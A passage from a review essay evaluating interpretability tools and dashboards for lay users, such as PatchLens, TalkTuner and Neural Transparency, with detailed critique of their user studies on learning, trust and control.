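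| Running a method is only one part of an experiment | Guide people before they work alone | Activities with tasks, prompts and hints |
| An uninformative result looks like a fault in the tool | Make sure that exploration can lead to a conclusion | Example prompts that the authors have tested |
| A result does not show its own limits | Explain the result and its limits in the same place | Short explanations in each view |
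| The model differs from familiar chatbots | Use large models and correct false expectations | Models on remote servers, and an introduction before the first run |

In the grid, each row is a token of the prompt and each column is a layer. Each cell shows the token that the logit lens ranks highest, with darker shading for a higher probability. Arrows between the cells show the direction of the computation, which the workshop heatmap did not show. Only 8 to 12 layers fit on the screen, while the largest available model has 126, so users can collapse layers.

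Clicking on a cell opens a list of its ten highest-ranked tokens. The grid also highlights the region above and to the left of the cell, so users can see which parts of the prompt could have influenced it.

Users patch an activation by dragging a cell from one prompt's grid to the same layer of another prompt's grid. A third grid shows the new run, with the cells that changed coloured differently from those the patch did not reach. In the Eiffel Tower example, users can read "France" in a cell, drag that cell onto the Colosseum prompt and see the answer change to "Paris". They can do this without writing code or translating a number into a claim about the model.

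PatchLens uses the original logit lens because newer versions require extra training for each model. The original works on any model the server offers, and it is easier to explain because it applies the same final step as the model itself. However, its readings may be less accurate.

When a patch has no effect, a researcher concludes that the relevant information is probably elsewhere, but a beginner may think that the prompt was wrong or the tool is broken. PatchLens reduces this risk by starting with examples that work. These examples could make learners overestimate how often patching produces a clear answer, so they also need to see a few failures.

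### Guided activities

A guided activity consists of short units, each with a task, an explanation of the concept behind it, prompts to load and a suggestion for a prompt the learner could write. Learners who get stuck can ask for hints, which begin with where to look and end with a complete working setup. Learners can also type their own prompts at any time.

One unit shows that the model has access only to what is in the prompt. The learner runs the supplied text, "Earlier I told you my favorite color. My favorite color is", and sees that the model has to guess the colour. The unit supplies the question and explains the result, so the learner can concentrate on reading the grid. Later units leave more of this work to the learner.

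Lincroft and colleagues chose this approach partly because earlier research on learning with simulations found that people learn less when they explore without guidance. Transformer Explainer's users also rated its guided cards as the most useful feature. But none of the studies of these tools compared versions with and without guidance, so they show that people like guidance but not how much they learn from it.

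Ten philosophy students from a later year of the same summer school used an early version of PatchLens for two hours with a worksheet. Nine completed the System Usability Scale, and their average score was 51.9, well below the benchmark of 68. Students found the controls manageable but could not work out what to do without help. The team moved the instructions into the tool and fixed a bug that had produced misleading results when a prompt ended in a space.

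The team rejected two of the students' suggestions. Two participants found the screen crowded, but they kept the dense grid because it shows how a prediction develops across the layers. The team also decided against letting users patch several places at once, because that would have made the results harder to interpret.

### An inconclusive comparison

Lincroft and colleagues then compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer. They randomly assigned online participants without formal AI training to one of the tools, and analysed the results of 61 people, 32 with PatchLens and 29 with Transformer Explainer. After using their tool, participants answered 13 multiple-choice questions on how language models produce text, including one on what it means when a model writes that it is "99% sure" the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin. The correct answer to that question is that the model predicts the percentage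 in the same way as the rest of the sentence.

PatchLens users answered 7.44 questions correctly on average and Transformer Explainer users 8.66, a difference of −1.22 questions (95 per cent confidence interval −2.78 to 0.34). The data are therefore compatible with Transformer Explainer users scoring almost three questions higher, with no difference, or with PatchLens users scoring about a third of a question higher.

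This does not mean that the tools taught equally well. To show that, researchers would have to decide in advance which differences are too small to matter, for example anything under one question, and then find an interval that lies entirely between −1 and 1. The actual interval is much too wide. Its width also explains why the study could easily have missed a real difference:

standard error ≈ (0.34 + 2.78) / 4 ≈ 0.78

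smallest difference with an 80 per cent chance of detection ≈ 2.8 × 0.78 ≈ 2.2

Lincroft and colleagues give the same figure, 2.20 questions. They would have needed about 200 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 1.22.

The groups also differed before they started. Transformer Explainer users were more interested in learning about AI, while PatchLens users had seen more about AI in the media and used it somewhat more often. Adjusting for two such differences barely changed the result (−1.28), so they probably do not explain the gap. Exclusions had a larger effect, as the difference shrank to −0.54 when the analysis included six people whom the team had removed, mainly for changing their answers to qualify for the study.

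One question put PatchLens users at a disadvantage. It asked what changes inside a model when a prompt includes three correctly labelled film reviews. Three of the four answers, including the correct one, mention the model's weights, a term that Transformer Explainer introduces and PatchLens's activities do not. A PatchLens user could understand that examples work as part of the prompt and still not recognise the right answer. Without this question, the difference is −0.91 out of 12.

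Transformer Explainer still did better in every version of the analysis. PatchLens is therefore unlikely to have a large advantage on this quiz, and it is quite possible that Transformer Explainer has a moderate one.

It is unclear whether users of either tool learned anything, because nobody took the quiz beforehand. PatchLens users did better than guessing on every topic, but 52 of the 61 participants already used generative AI at least several times a week and may have known some of the answers. Lincroft and colleagues left out a first quiz to save time and to avoid drawing attention to the material. A third group that took the quiz without using either tool would have provided a baseline while avoiding both problems.

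The quiz also left out what only PatchLens teaches. To be fair, the team included only topics that both tools could cover, so no question was about layers, logit lens readings or patches. Participants gained no points for learning that a high-ranking word in a middle layer may have no effect on the model's answer. The study therefore cannot show whether non-specialists learn to read the evidence that researchers use, which is a central question for anyone who wants to open these tools to the public.

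### Prompts of their own

The groups differed much more in what they tried. Of the 32 people using PatchLens, 21 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of the 29 using Transformer Explainer. Nine Transformer Explainer users ran no prompts. The others wrote nearly all of theirs by adding words to the example sentence already on the screen.

PatchLens users often reused the structure of a tutorial question and changed its content. After the unit on the favourite colour, one participant asked about a favourite kind of pet and also wrote, "What is my mother's name again? I told you yesterday". Another borrowed a pattern the tutorial had used for wrong arithmetic and typed "Cats are made up of small mice. Dogs are made up of small". Lincroft and colleagues conclude that people need examples of good questions as well as permission to ask their own.

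This is a useful idea for designers, but comparing PatchLens with Transformer Explainer exaggerates the effect of the tool itself. Each PatchLens unit suggested that learners try their own prompt, and PatchLens shows no results until someone runs one, whereas Transformer Explainer displays a complete example as soon as it opens. Learners might have entered many more prompts in Transformer Explainer if it had come with similar suggestions.

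The result is also hard to reconcile with the earlier study by Cho and colleagues, whose participants rated the option to use their own text among the tool's best features. Some of those participants clearly did enter their own words. People may also value an option they rarely use, which is a good reason to record what they do instead of relying on ratings alone.

Neither study shows that writing prompts helped anyone learn. PatchLens users wrote far more prompts and scored lower on the quiz on average, but the quiz did not cover the topics of their experiments.

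### The interface or the material

PatchLens users reported less mental effort. On a scale from 0 to 10, their median rating was 7, compared with 8 for Transformer Explainer. To measure the difference, Lincroft and colleagues compared every PatchLens user with every Transformer Explainer user:

*δ* = share of pairs in which the PatchLens rating is higher − share in which it is lower

The result was −0.38 (interval −0.61 to −0.12). Of the four measures of experience, only this one differed clearly between the groups. Both tools scored below the usual usability benchmark, and PatchLens averaged 59.1.

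Lower effort is an advantage if people learn as much, but the study could not establish that they did. Transformer Explainer also covers material that PatchLens leaves out, such as how attention combines information, so its users may have worked harder because they had more to learn.

Participants also described what had confused them and what they would improve. The table shows the percentage of each group that mentioned a problem.

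| Problem | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding or carrying out an action | 34% | 10% |
| Understanding the rows, layers, cells or values | 38% | 24% |
| Unfamiliar terms or missing background knowledge | 9% | 45% |
| General confusion | 6% | 34% |
| Poor usability in general | 3% | 28% |

Lincroft and colleagues conclude that PatchLens users had trouble with the interface, while Transformer Explainer users had trouble with the material. The figures for actions and unfamiliar terms support this conclusion. One PatchLens user spent a long time dragging cells and doubted that dragging had ever worked, while a Transformer Explainer user found the technical terms hard to grasp. If the conclusion is right, it is encouraging because designers can improve a control more easily than they can simplify a neural network.

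But the division is not clear-cut. More than a third of PatchLens users had trouble understanding what the grid showed. Someone who does not know what a layer is will struggle with a column of the grid, which is as much a problem with the material as with the interface. More than a quarter of the other group complained about usability in general. PatchLens users may also have mentioned technical terms less often because they had met few of them.

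The answers are weak evidence because they averaged only 14 to 16 words and the two researchers who sorted them into categories often disagreed at first. The table shows the categories they settled on after discussion.

Lincroft and colleagues also use these answers to reinterpret the fall in scores that Zhao and colleagues found for language models. They suggest that the way the article represented the model, rather than the difficulty of the subject, may have caused the fall. But scores also fell among people who saw no article, which is a problem for both this explanation and the one Zhao and colleagues offer.

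### Confidence and knowledge

After the quiz, participants rated how well they could explain each of the nine topics it covered. PatchLens users gave themselves 3.45 out of 5 on average and Transformer Explainer users 3.30, although PatchLens users had answered 57 per cent of the questions correctly and Transformer Explainer users 67 per cent. To compare ratings with scores, Lincroft and colleagues converted each rating *r* to a scale from 0 to 1:

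converted rating = (*r* − 1) / 4

On this scale, PatchLens users rated their understanding higher than their actual accuracy on six of the nine topics, while Transformer Explainer users did so on only one. The gaps for PatchLens users were largest on the three topics where they scored lowest: how examples in a prompt work, whether a confident answer is a correct one, and whether a model looks up its answers or generates them.

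These gaps could mean that PatchLens makes people overconfident, but they depend heavily on how the ratings were converted to percentages. The conversion treats a rating of 3 as 50 per cent, which participants may not have meant. Fifteen of the 61 gave every topic the same rating, so their ratings could not follow their scores from topic to topic. In both groups, though, people with higher average ratings tended to know more, which suggests that the ratings partly reflected what people knew. Because nobody rated the nine topics beforehand, the study cannot show whether PatchLens raised people's confidence or whether they were already confident.

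PatchLens does not show on the result itself that a successful patch applies to only one layer, one position and one pair of prompts. Lincroft and colleagues acknowledge that they only partly met their goal of stating such limits where people read the result. A designer could add a sentence under the third grid saying that another pair of landmarks may give a different result, and offer one to try.

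Combining the two tools might also help, because Transformer Explainer teaches the vocabulary that PatchLens leaves out, and PatchLens lets people test what happens inside the model. Lincroft and colleagues suggest that learners could study the architecture before intervening on it. An experiment that varied the order could show whether people read the grid more easily once they know what a layer does, or understand the architecture better once they have changed an activation themselves.

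## Whether seeing model internals leads to well-founded trust and control

PatchLens users tended to rate their own understanding higher than their quiz scores justified. Sceptics expect that seeing the internals of a model they use every day will likewise raise people's confidence without improving their understanding. People who want to open the tools, by contrast, think that users already hold false beliefs about models, and that a look inside will correct these beliefs and help users notice faults and change what they dislike.

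"Trust" is a slippery outcome to measure. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* notes that researchers have used the word for anything from faith in a model's accuracy to a detailed grasp of its mechanism. What matters to a user is whether trust follows reliability, and a study could measure this with one reliable model and one unreliable one:

trust gap = average trust in the reliable model − average trust in the unreliable model

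Suppose that people without a display rate their trust in the reliable model at 5.5 out of 7 and in the unreliable one at 4.5, while people with a display give ratings of 6.0 and 5.5. The display has raised average trust from 5.0 to 5.75 and halved the gap between the two models. Researchers who measured only the average would consider the display a success.

### Data scientists and a spike at 38

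In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether common explanation tools help data scientists find faults. They interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems that come up in their work, such as missing values filled in badly. They then planted several of these problems in 1994 US census data and trained models to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000.

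Each participant used either InterpretML or SHAP. InterpretML builds a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each input, so users can inspect the curves one by one. SHAP divides each prediction of a more complex model among the inputs.

Eleven data scientists worked through a notebook containing the data, a model, an interpretability tool and a set of questions, with a printed tutorial to help them. There were six problems to find. In one, the researchers had replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with the average age, 38, which made predicted income jump at that age. Four of the 11 noticed something odd. Another participant saw the jump, didn't know the reason, and concluded that since the explanation clearly showed it, it "makes sense". Only one person noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same category under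 three names. Participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most. These participants had less confidence in the model, so they had evidently looked at the charts' content. But they were about as confident in the explanations, and about as willing to deploy the model, as everyone else. Across all groups, roughly two thirds rated the model as ready for deployment, and few people voiced suspicion.

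Only 5.6 per cent of participants accurately described the score axis on the chart that explains a single prediction, and only 1.9 per cent did so for the chart of overall importance. The marking was strict, since people who repeated the axis title got credit only for a superficial answer. Still, about half of the participants did not understand the axis at all, and many of them took the scores for the model's predictions or the true labels. Even a correct reading of the scores has limits. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows that counting an exact copy of one input as a separate input can change the other inputs' scores without changing any prediction.

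Some of the data scientists' trust had little to do with the charts. One reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right", and another accepted scores without fully understanding them because the tool was popular. Users could easily trust a well-known website for SAE features for the same reasons.

Experience helped, though less than the paper suggests. People with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Kaur and colleagues call the negative correlation between experience and confidence in the model strong, but at −0.27 it accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation. A participant with two months of experience worried about the spike in age, while one with four years saw no problems in manipulated charts. Participants did have some sense of how well they understood the charts, as their confidence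 in reading them correlated with accuracy at 0.49.

### Too many bathrooms

Testing a model simple enough for anyone to read can show whether problems remain when misreading is unlikely. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight inputs. The two-input version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the inputs and the prediction. Everybody saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

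People who saw the two-input model's weights were best at guessing what it would predict, so they understood it by the prediction tests that many researchers favour. But they did not follow its predictions on ordinary apartments any more closely than other participants did, although doing so would have helped because the model was more accurate than they were.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model does not account for that odd combination and adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, so its price is far too high. Participants who could see the weights corrected the price less than those who could not, even though the weights could help them see why it was wrong. The result was the same in the second experiment, which scaled the prices down to typical American levels.

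Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. Another possibility is anchoring. Participants first had to guess the model's prediction, and those who could calculate it had a high number in mind when they gave their own estimate.

The third experiment changed this order. Participants estimated all the prices before they knew that a model existed, and revised their estimates later. The researchers measured how far each person moved:

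weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.1 million and settles on $1 million has given the prediction a weight of 0.5. This measures reliance by what people do, which is useful because reported confidence can mislead. In the first experiment, people who saw the simple model's weights reported more confidence in their model than people who saw the eight-input model without weights, but they did not follow its predictions any more closely.

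Showing the model's weights did not significantly affect the weight of advice, and this time it did not make people worse at correcting the model's mistakes. Having their own view may protect people from being misled. But the third experiment also changed the procedure in other ways, so it can't establish which change made the difference.

### A chatbot's guess about its user

Both of these studies concern models that turn a short list of inputs into one number or category. Readers couldn't follow a language model's weights if they were printed beside its answer, so designers have to pick something in the activations and name it. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents TalkTuner, a system that displays the chatbot's apparent guesses about its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status next to the conversation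 and lets the user change them.

TalkTuner reads the guesses with linear probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations. The researchers had two language models write thousands of conversations with imaginary users, such as a child or a wealthy person. They ran the conversations through LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta, added the words "I think the age of this user is" (or gender, and so on), and saved the activation *x* at the last token. A probe is a list of weights *θ* that turns this activation into a probability:

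*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*θ*·*x*))

The probes were right 94 to 98 per cent of the time on conversations held back from training. This was an easy test, because the simulated users had instructions to reveal their age or gender.

The software changes a guess by adding a direction to the activations in ten of the model's layers. The directions that read the guesses best were not the best at changing the answers, so the researchers trained a second set of probes for control. With the control probes, GPT-4 correctly identified which of two answers was meant for which kind of user on 93 to 100 per cent of test questions, compared with 80 to 93 per cent with the reading probes. The bar a user sees and the button she presses therefore have the same label but rely on different directions in the model, and the dashboard does not show this.

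Nineteen people, nearly all of them students or researchers, asked the chatbot for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They used a plain chat window, then one with the dashboard and one that also had its controls. After six turns, the guesses about their age, gender and education were right 78 per cent of the time. Across all turns, the guesses were less accurate for women (59 per cent) than for men (70 per cent).

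Ten participants linked their trust to whether the chatbot's guess about them was right, which Chen and colleagues describe as calibrating trust. This basis for trust is in one respect better than any in the earlier studies, because users know their own age and can check the display without training. But a chatbot can correctly identify a user as a 30-year-old woman and still recommend a dangerous exercise plan, so a correct guess gives users little reason to trust its advice more.

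The controls let people run a more relevant test. One man asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, set his socioeconomic status to low, and got a plan for eight days. Three users got longer or more detailed answers after they set their gender to male. A woman who also got better answers as a "male" user said it made her sad that the settings for a better answer did not match her profile. So the display lowered her trust for a reason she had found herself. Nearly half of the participants noticed some kind of bias in the answers. This is the best evidence so far that non-specialists can use a model's internals to find a fault that matters to them.

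The discoveries still call for some caution because conversations written to reflect a user's gender are likely to contain stereotypes, which the control direction may have picked up. Adding the direction at a high strength could produce an exaggerated answer that no real low-income user would receive. Chen and colleagues also assume that the model represents the four attributes independently. If it doesn't, changing one may affect another. A user who suspects a bias could check by stating her gender or income in an ordinary message and comparing the answers.

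Participants wanted to keep the dashboard, rating their wish to see the chatbot's guesses about them at 6.1 out of 7 and to use the controls at 6.0. But five described the guesses as uncomfortable, and seven worried about privacy. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses because the model had classified him as a woman. Although the display showed the wrong gender, it accurately showed why he was getting those suggestions, which is arguably more useful than showing his gender correctly.

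### Drawing a chatbot's personality

TalkTuner shows what a model has inferred about a user. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) aims to show people designing a chatbot how it will behave before they talk to it. They design the chatbot by writing a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation starts. An instruction to be supportive may produce a chatbot that agrees with everything, and the designer may not find out until much later.

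The interface covers eight traits: empathy, sociality, encouragement, humour, formality, toxicity, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up). For each trait, the software computes a direction in the activations of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model:

1. Another language model writes five pairs of system prompts, one asking for the trait and one for its opposite, along with 40 situations, such as a friend losing a job.
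2. Llama answers every situation under every prompt, which makes 400 answers.
3. A third model rates how strongly each answer shows the trait, from 0 to 100. The software keeps answers above 50 from the prompts that ask for the trait and answers below 50 from the others.
4. It averages the activations in each group and subtracts one average from the other. The result is the trait's direction, *b*.

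To score a user's system prompt, the software takes the activation *a* at its last token and measures how far it extends along that direction:

*s* = (*a* · *b*) / ‖*b*‖

It then divides the score by the most extreme score from prompts written to express the trait as strongly as possible, so every trait runs from −1 to 1. An empathy score of 0.3 appears as 0.3 for "empathetic" and 0 for "unempathetic".

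The scores appear in a sunburst, a circular chart around an avatar of the chatbot. An inner ring divides the traits into positive (green), negative (red) and neutral (grey). Each trait has a wedge outside this ring, and a higher score makes the wedge longer. Hovering over a wedge shows a short description and highlights the opposite trait.

Karny and colleagues checked the scores against prompts that a language model had written to express each trait at one of five levels. The level explained 73 to 90 per cent of the variation in the scores for five traits, about 56 per cent for sycophancy and encouragement, and only 34 per cent for hallucination. The scores for two of the three traits that the team included for safety are therefore among the least reliable. More importantly, this check compares the score with what the prompt asks for, so it does not show that a chatbot with a high honesty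 score tells the truth in conversation.

### Eleven misjudged traits

Eighty people took part online. Each wrote a system prompt for an emotional-support companion, predicted its traits, and then chatted with it for up to ten minutes. Forty-two saw the sunburst before they chatted, and the other 38 saw only definitions of the traits.

In the main result, participants misjudged 11 of 15 traits (a sixteenth, "toxic", never appeared in the scores). They expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, honest and funny than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic and less serious. They made these predictions before anyone saw the display, so the result concerns the need for such a tool, not its effect.

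The finding that participants misjudged these traits also depends on treating the scores as the truth. A participant who rated empathy 9 out of 10 and got a score of 0.5 counts as having overestimated it, but the two scales have no common unit. A score of 1 stands for the most extreme prompt the researchers happened to generate, and nobody told participants that a 10 meant this. Shorter prompts also scored higher than longer ones with the same meaning, so a participant could appear overoptimistic just for writing a long prompt. The mistakes on the 11 traits also overlap, because participants gave only eight ratings, each running from a trait to its opposite. Six of the 11 traits are opposite ends of the same three ratings, such as honest and sycophantic.

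People were better at judging which prompts would produce more of a trait. Their predictions correlated with the scores on all 15 traits, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that the coarse rating scale may have understated people's accuracy. The conclusion that users have systematically wrong expectations may be correct, but establishing it would require comparing their predictions with how the chatbots behaved.

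### More trust, same behaviour

The sunburst did not change what people did. Those who saw it wrote an average of 1.64 different prompts, compared with 1.58 for the others, and sent about as many messages. Their finished chatbots had similar scores on every trait. They were no more confident that they could predict unwanted behaviour, or more satisfied with the character they had made. Participants did not repeat the trait predictions afterwards, so the study can't show whether the display made their predictions more accurate.

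Participants still rated the interface highly, at 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness and 6.05 for wanting to see it again. At the end, they also reported more trust in their chatbot than the other group did (5.60 compared with 5.13 out of 7, *p* = 0.042). The 2026 conference version of *Neural Transparency* repeats that the interface significantly increased trust.

That claim is weaker than it sounds. Participants had also rated their trust before the display appeared, and the group that was about to see it already trusted the chatbot somewhat more (*p* = 0.193). When Karny and colleagues compared how much trust changed in each group, they found no significant difference (*p* = 0.437). The final difference may therefore be partly one that the groups started with. It was also the only one of ten comparisons of questionnaire answers to fall below the usual threshold. If the ten were independent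 and the display had no effect at all, the chance of at least one such result would be

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

The comparisons do overlap, so this figure is only a rough guide.

Even if the display did raise trust, that trust may not be well founded. Karny and colleagues attribute the increase to "procedural transparency", meaning that users saw measurable evidence of how their prompt affected the model's activations. They argue that this is not overconfidence, because users did not feel any better able to predict the chatbot. A sceptic would draw the opposite conclusion, because users who trusted the chatbot without understanding it would also report more trust but feel no surer of what it would do.

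The study could not distinguish between these readings because it had no placebo group. If some participants had seen an equally attractive sunburst with random scores and trusted their chatbots just as much, seeing the model's process could not have been the reason. Participants with the display also pressed a button, waited for an analysis and read an explanation of the chart, any of which might make a product seem more serious. Because everyone designed a similar chatbot for a similar purpose, the study also could not compare trust in reliable and unreliable versions, so it is unknown whether any of the added trust was deserved.

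One participant reported asking for truth and honesty, seeing on the chart that "it wasn't prioritized", and then receiving false information from the chatbot. The display gave a correct warning in this case, and a better study could measure how often it gives correct warnings and how often it gives false ones.

### Fewer controls

Karny and colleagues suggest, as future work, letting people change a trait as well as see it. *Designing Intuitive Interfaces for Feature Steering of LLMs* (2025) describes an interface that lets lay users do this. It runs on Llama 3.1 8B through Ember, a service from the interpretability company Goodfire that gives other programs access to a model's features. The design team found that existing interfaces overwhelm people with too many features to steer and prompts to try. In the team's tests, lay users got the most out of steering when they built a persona for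 a particular purpose. The interface therefore simplifies the controls and shows responses so that users can compare them and learn what a change does.

Non-specialists facing thousands of features do not know where to start, but they can compare two answers without knowing what an activation is. Steering can also be quicker than writing prompts. Five TalkTuner users compared its buttons with prompting without being asked, and preferred the buttons because they did not have to type out their details repeatedly.

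Users lose the ability to ask questions the designer did not foresee. TalkTuner offers only two genders because the researchers' synthetic data for non-binary users conflated gender identity with sexual orientation. Participants asked for a non-binary option and for ethnicity. Leaving out a poor control was reasonable, but someone who wants to know how the chatbot treats non-binary people cannot find out from the dashboard. Personas that combine several features under one name have a further drawback. If a user makes the chatbot friendlier and it becomes worse at arithmetic, she can't tell which feature is responsible or turn down only that one.

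A short list of controls also makes each label more persuasive. In AuditBench, steering models towards honesty often made them report faults they did not have, which a lay user pressing a button marked "honest" would have no reason to expect. Designers can restore some of the detail that simplification removes by letting users open a persona to see its features, and by running the same change on a few unrelated questions to reveal side effects. To test whether steering gives people more control than prompting, researchers could have one group steer a chatbot and another prompt it towards the same goal, such as a tutor that gives hints but never answers, and measure how often each group's chatbot keeps to it.

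### Limits where people read the result

Designers can respond to unearned trust by stating a method's limits next to its results. Manuals and tutorials seem to be the wrong place for them. Kaur and colleagues' participants had a tutorial that explained the scores, but most still could not describe the axis.

The best direct evidence for putting the warning beside the result comes from Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' fourth experiment, which again used apartments with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Half of the 800 participants saw a red warning above the apartment that this combination was unusual, with a request to take this into account. Without the warning, participants who could see the model's weights again corrected its price less than those who could not. With it, both groups corrected the price more, and the difference between them was no longer significant.

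The difference almost disappeared for one of the two unusual apartments (*p* = 0.996). A smaller harm may have remained for the other, which was even stranger (*p* = 0.10). Both apartments were invented and had no true price, so "correcting" means moving away from a prediction that was obviously too high.

The message worked under favourable conditions. It named the problem with the case on the screen and told people what to do, which a standing notice that explanations may be inaccurate does not. The researchers also knew which apartments the model would get wrong, because they had chosen them for that reason. They suggest training a second model to spot unusual cases, which is feasible for apartments but much harder for a chatbot, where nobody has a list of the inputs on which a probe or a feature label fails.

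Some limits are already known, though, and designers could show them now. TalkTuner displays "unknown" until the conversation contains enough information for a guess. It could also tell users that, in testing, its guesses were less accurate for women. The sunburst could show the hallucination wedge in a paler colour, with a note that the score only loosely matches even the prompt's instructions. Such notes are specific enough to affect decisions, such as whether to check the chatbot's facts.

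People may stop noticing warnings that appear too often. Participants in the fourth experiment saw the red message on two of the eight apartments in the test, and might soon have ignored it if it had appeared on all eight. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose two alternatives that add no text: asking people for their own judgement before they see the model's, as in the third experiment, and hiding the internals until someone asks for them. Neither these alternatives nor the red message has been tested directly on a display of a language model's activations.
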